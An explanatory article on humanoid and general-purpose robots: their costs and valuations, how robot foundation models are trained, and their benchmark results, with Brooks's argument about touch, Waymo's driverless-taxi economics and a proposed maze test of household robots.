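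Much of the demand for humanoids comes from the Chinese state. Reuters reviewed nearly 1,000 public purchases and found that governments in China spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related equipment in the first half of 2026, up from $6 million in the same period of 2024 (*China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Some of those robots go to training centres, where people steer them through chores to produce data for training other robots.

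Investors are paying for what humanoids might do later. On Unitree's first day of trading in Shanghai in August, the market valued the company at about $50 billion. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was 1.82 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is roughly $270 million, and some of it came from robot dogs. Unitree is profitable, but its first-day valuation was nearly 140 times a year's sales. Figure, an American maker, is valued at $39 billion, according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. That is about eleven times iRobot's peak value. Agility is valued much lower. Churchill Capital XI's shareholders approved a $2.5 billion merger with it in November, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les actionnaires de Churchill Capital XI approuvent la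 SPAC de 2,5 milliards* (2026).

Single-purpose robots are far more common than humanoids. More than five million industrial robots now work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). An industrial arm could do many jobs, but engineers usually install and program it for one. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, and robot lawnmowers have sold in the millions. American and Canadian companies ordered $1.89 billion worth of industrial robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026). Smart Analytics Global expects the humanoid industry to bring in only about $1.6 billion worldwide in all of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder* (2026).

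### Why build a robot like a person?

Buildings and tools suit people, so a robot of human size and shape could use stairs, doors and screwdrivers without anyone altering them. One design could also serve many jobs. Figure's chief executive, whom Brooks quotes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), describes the alternative as millions of types of robot, each with its own task, which was the difficulty iRobot faced. Figure also argues that its robots can learn from ordinary video of people at work because they see and move much as people do.

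The price has fallen a long way. A humanoid that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s has an equivalent today at around $50,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. But a cheap robot can still be an expensive worker if it is slow. Howard Morgan, an investor in the American maker Apptronik, expects its robots to cost customers about $80,000 a year and calls that cheap for a machine that can work several shifts, according to PYMNTS's *Apptronik Raises $520 Million to Roll Out Humanoid Robot* (2026). Suppose such a robot runs for 7,000 hours a year, or about 19 hours a day, and works at a fraction $s$ of a person's speed. The work a person does in an hour then costs

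$$\frac{80{,}000}{7{,}000 \times s} \text{ dollars}.$$

At full human speed this comes to about $11, less than most factory wages in rich countries. But the Chinese maker UBTech says its Walker S2 is only 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*), which would raise the cost to between $23 and $38. If UBTech meets its target of 80% by 2027, the cost would fall to $14, not counting the cost of anyone needed to watch the robot or change its hands between tasks.

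Legs bring further problems. People store energy in their tendons with each step and use it again for the next, while today's humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors. A bigger battery makes the robot heavier, so it drains faster. The robots also fall. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size one that is walking, and warns against taking comfort from the small models in videos. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass rises eightfold. It also has twice as far to fall, so the energy of the fall rises with the fourth power of its size:

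$$E = mgh \propto s^3 \times s = s^4, \qquad 2^4 = 16,$$

where $s$ is now the change in size. (Brooks himself uses the eightfold figure.) He has a commercial interest here, because his current company sells warehouse robots on wheels, but the physics doesn't depend on it.

Many robots that companies sell as humanoids already lack some human features. The Galbot G1, which works in shops, has two arms on a base with four wheels. Reflex, which answers the door at its maker's workshop in Brooklyn, has pincers and a wheeled pedestal. Brooks predicted in 2025 that humanoids would get wheels and simple grippers and that people would still call them humanoids.

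This weakens the case for copying the human body more than the case for a general-purpose robot. Factory floors are flat, so a robot with wheels and two arms can do nearly everything there that one with legs could. Legs are more useful in a house with stairs. Analyst Poe Zhao told Reuters that the economics don't yet support widespread use, but still sees potential in homes and care facilities.

### How a robot foundation model works

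The attempt to make one robot do many jobs depends on its software. A robot foundation model is a large network trained on recordings from many robots and tasks, which a company can then adapt to a particular machine. Most are vision-language-action models, and *RobotWorld* (2026) gives RT-2, OpenVLA and π0 as examples. In outline, such a model works like this:

1. The robot sends the network its camera pictures, the positions of its joints and an instruction such as "put the bread on the plate".
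2. A part of the network that has already learned from pictures and text on the web works out what is in the scene and what the words refer to.
3. Another part produces a short sequence of movements.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the movements, takes new pictures and starts again.

To train the network, engineers usually record people operating robots by remote control. In its simplest form, training reduces the error

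$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \left\lVert a_{t+k} - \hat{a}_{t+k} \right\rVert^2,$$

where $a$ is the movement the person made at each moment, $\hat{a}$ is the network's prediction, and $T$ is the length of the sequence. The network therefore learns to copy, without anyone writing a reward for each task. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, used sequences of ten movements in some of its tests. At 20 movements a second, that is half a second of action. Predicting several at once means that a slow network doesn't have to run for every motor command, but the robot may react late if something moves in the meantime.

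Newer designs also predict what the cameras will see after each movement, which brings them closer to the world models LeCun wants to build.

Training on many tasks should help because tasks share parts. A robot that has learned to grip the handle of a pan has learned something about gripping mugs, and the pictures from the web may let it recognise a mug that no robot has handled. But this training needs a great many recordings. Xiaomi trained a later model, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), on more than 100,000 hours. The industry has about 500,000 hours of good data and may need 100 million, according to estimates in TV Azteca's *Hacen Kung-fu pero fallan en las fábricas* (2026), though nobody can know how much is needed until a robot works well enough.

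In principle, robots could collect this data themselves. Ten thousand robots, each running 7,000 hours a year, would record 70 million hours a year and could close the gap in about a year and a half. Companies shipped nearly four times that many humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. But a robot that repeats the same dance in a theme park adds almost nothing new after the first day. Prices at Asimov, a San Francisco start-up that collects data from people at work, suggest how much variety is worth. A customer's first three-hour visit from a cleaner covered in sensors is free, but later visits start at $10 an hour.

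### Success in familiar and unfamiliar kitchens

The best-known tests show how much a robot's success depends on the setting. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) trained several models on 50 demonstrations and tested them in two simulated environments. LIBERO mostly has tidy scenes with a few objects, while RoboCasa has kitchens with varied layouts and contents.

| Model | LIBERO | RoboCasa, all tasks | RoboCasa, picking up and placing |
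|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1 (Nvidia) | 93.9% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| π0 (Physical Intelligence) | 94.4% | 42.4% | 14.0% |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 96.9% | 41.4% | 21.5% |
| The researchers' own | 97.9% | 50.0% | 35.3% |

In the kitchens, three of the four robots failed more than three-quarters of the time at picking something up and putting it elsewhere, which is most of what a household robot would do. Someone who saw only the first column might think they were nearly ready to sell.

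Scores are rising quickly, though. By July, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* had reached 74.5% on RoboCasa. On RoboCasa365, a larger version that includes combinations of tasks absent from training, it averaged 57.4%, compared with 46.6% for the best earlier method. Its biggest gain was on those new combinations. The models were trained differently, so the scores don't isolate the effect of design, but the result is consistent with the idea that more varied data helps robots with unfamiliar work.

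Tests on real robots are slower and smaller. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested each of seven models under familiar and changed conditions, in more than 800 attempts of 90 seconds each. The tasks included stacking a block, folding a towel and opening a toy-sized oven. ACT, a fairly small network that learns from demonstrations without a foundation model's broad training, succeeded in 9 of 50 trials under familiar conditions and 3 of 40 under changed ones. It folded the towel in two of five tries under familiar conditions and never under changed ones. With so few trials, luck could explain some of the difference, but even 9 in 50 is far too low for a product.

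A success rate can also leave out damage. If the score records only whether the cup reached the shelf, a robot that broke a plate on the way still counts as successful. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) found that robots in simulated homes made many mistakes that the usual scoring doesn't report.

### Can a robot learn touch from video?

Brooks argues that more video of people using their hands won't solve the problem, because video leaves out touch and dexterity depends on touch. In 2025 both Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoids on this kind of video. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts.

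He says the successes of machine learning relied on people having already found a good way to record the signal. Programs that transcribe speech learn from sound that has already been split into bands of frequencies, by methods that telephone engineers developed to keep speech intelligible over a crowded line. Image-recognition networks have a structure partly copied from the visual system of cats and monkeys, and language models start from writing, which people invented to carry language across distance and time. Nobody has an established way to record touch, store it and play it back.

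The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In one Swedish experiment, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

But she did light it, and she had practised with working fingertips all her life. A robot that never had touch might learn to make better use of its eyes. Brooks also acknowledges that language models became fluent without the experience of the world that researchers had expected them to need, so people's reliance on a sense doesn't prove that machines need it too. His argument is strongest for tasks where a camera can't help, such as reaching into a bag, recognising the objects inside by feel and pulling out the right one, which people can do.

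Brooks also cited fifteen chores that his colleague Benjie Holson had proposed as a "Humanoid Olympics", all of which an eight-year-old could do, but this evidence is now out of date. Holson chose chores he thought existing methods couldn't handle. To make a peanut butter sandwich, for example, a robot has to pick up a knife and adjust its grip until it can scoop and spread, as IEEE Spectrum's *Humanoid robot olympics* explains. Holson thought spreading would require a sense of force, and turning a sock the right way out would require a hand with many fingers. At the time, he expected home robots to take another 15 years, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

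Three months later, Physical Intelligence announced that it had fine-tuned its latest model to do several of these tasks, including ones involving peanut butter, a greasy pan and a key in a lock. The model used only cameras and pincers. Holson wrote that he had been "wrong on all those counts."

This is a good answer to the claim that such chores need touch, but it doesn't settle the argument about human video, because Physical Intelligence also trains on recordings from robots. The company also had to fine-tune its model for the chores, whereas an eight-year-old who can spread peanut butter needs no special training to spread jam. Figure has focused on vision, but the robot it announced in October 2025 also has touch sensors in its fingertips.

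Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Laundry robots may provide an earlier test of that prediction. Weave, which uses Physical Intelligence's models to fold clothes, added recordings from its own robots to the model's training data. This halved how often a person had to step in per load and cut repeated failed grasps by 42%. Someone still has to be available to help, so the robots save money only if one person can look after several at once.

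### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi does one job, yet it has cost far more to develop than any robot vacuum. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009. It broke Jones's rule that a robot should rely on technology that already works, and it needed an owner with enough money to fund a long development.

Waymo's driverless taxi service completed about 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, or 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company has about 4,000 cars and has borrowed $5 billion to expand.

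A rough sum shows why Waymo wants so many more cars. Suppose each one replaces a driver who would earn $20 an hour, for 16 hours a day. That saves

$$20 \times 16 \times 365 \approx \$117{,}000 \text{ per car per year}.$$

The saving is about $470 million a year for 4,000 cars, so it would take more than ten years to cover the $5 billion. It would take about two years with 20,000 cars. This calculation leaves out the cost of the cars, their sensors and the people who help them remotely. It also doesn't account for the cars driving nearly half their miles without a passenger, though human taxi drivers also drive around empty.

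Waymo can spread its fixed cost without serving many different industries, because driving is such a common job and is much the same from one city to the next. The work of a floor cleaner or a hospital porter varies more from building to building, and fewer people do it. Driving also had better data, because a car can record its camera views together with the exact movements of the steering wheel and pedals as a person drives.

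Waymo automated driving by adding sensors and a computer to the car, which already had motors and wheels. The argument for the human shape would instead favor building a humanoid to sit in the driver's seat, since it could drive any car on the road. Motorists gave up the horse's ability to steer itself when they switched to cars, and more than a century later engineers restored some of that ability without copying the horse or the human driver.

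### Animal skills as a by-product

Training robots to do chores might give them some of a rat's abilities, even though companies aren't aiming for that. A robot that tidies a house needs to remember where it saw things, find its way between rooms and notice that a toy has rolled under a sofa. Animals have these skills, and a company that sells household robots has a good reason to train for them.

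Physical Intelligence has some early results. It has given its models a memory that lets them carry out tasks longer than ten minutes. It has also studied how models begin to transfer what they see in human videos to a robot's own movements. This transfer is closer to a by-product, because it emerges as the models get larger.

Researchers could adapt the radial arm maze into a household test of whether general training produces rat-level competence. A robot in a kitchen it had never seen would have to collect food from four of eight cupboards without reopening any it had already searched. Bugaud estimates that rodents manage the original version about 70% of the time. The food should be in odd places so that the robot couldn't succeed by knowing from text that people keep biscuits near the kettle. Other tests could require the robot to look for an object that had rolled out of sight, or to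 go around a glass door to reach something it could see.

The robot must not have practised these tests, and it should get no more trials than a rat. Researchers would also need to test a second robot with the same body and memory, trained on only one kind of chore. If the broadly trained robot did much better than the second across many variations of the tests, and about as well as the rats, its general training would probably be the reason. If it needed fine-tuning for each test, as Physical Intelligence's model did for Holson's chores, its abilities would be closer to a collection of narrow skills.

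A robot that passed the test would still do only part of what a rat does. It could learn to fold laundry without learning to find its own food, hide from a cat or keep running for two years with no technician.
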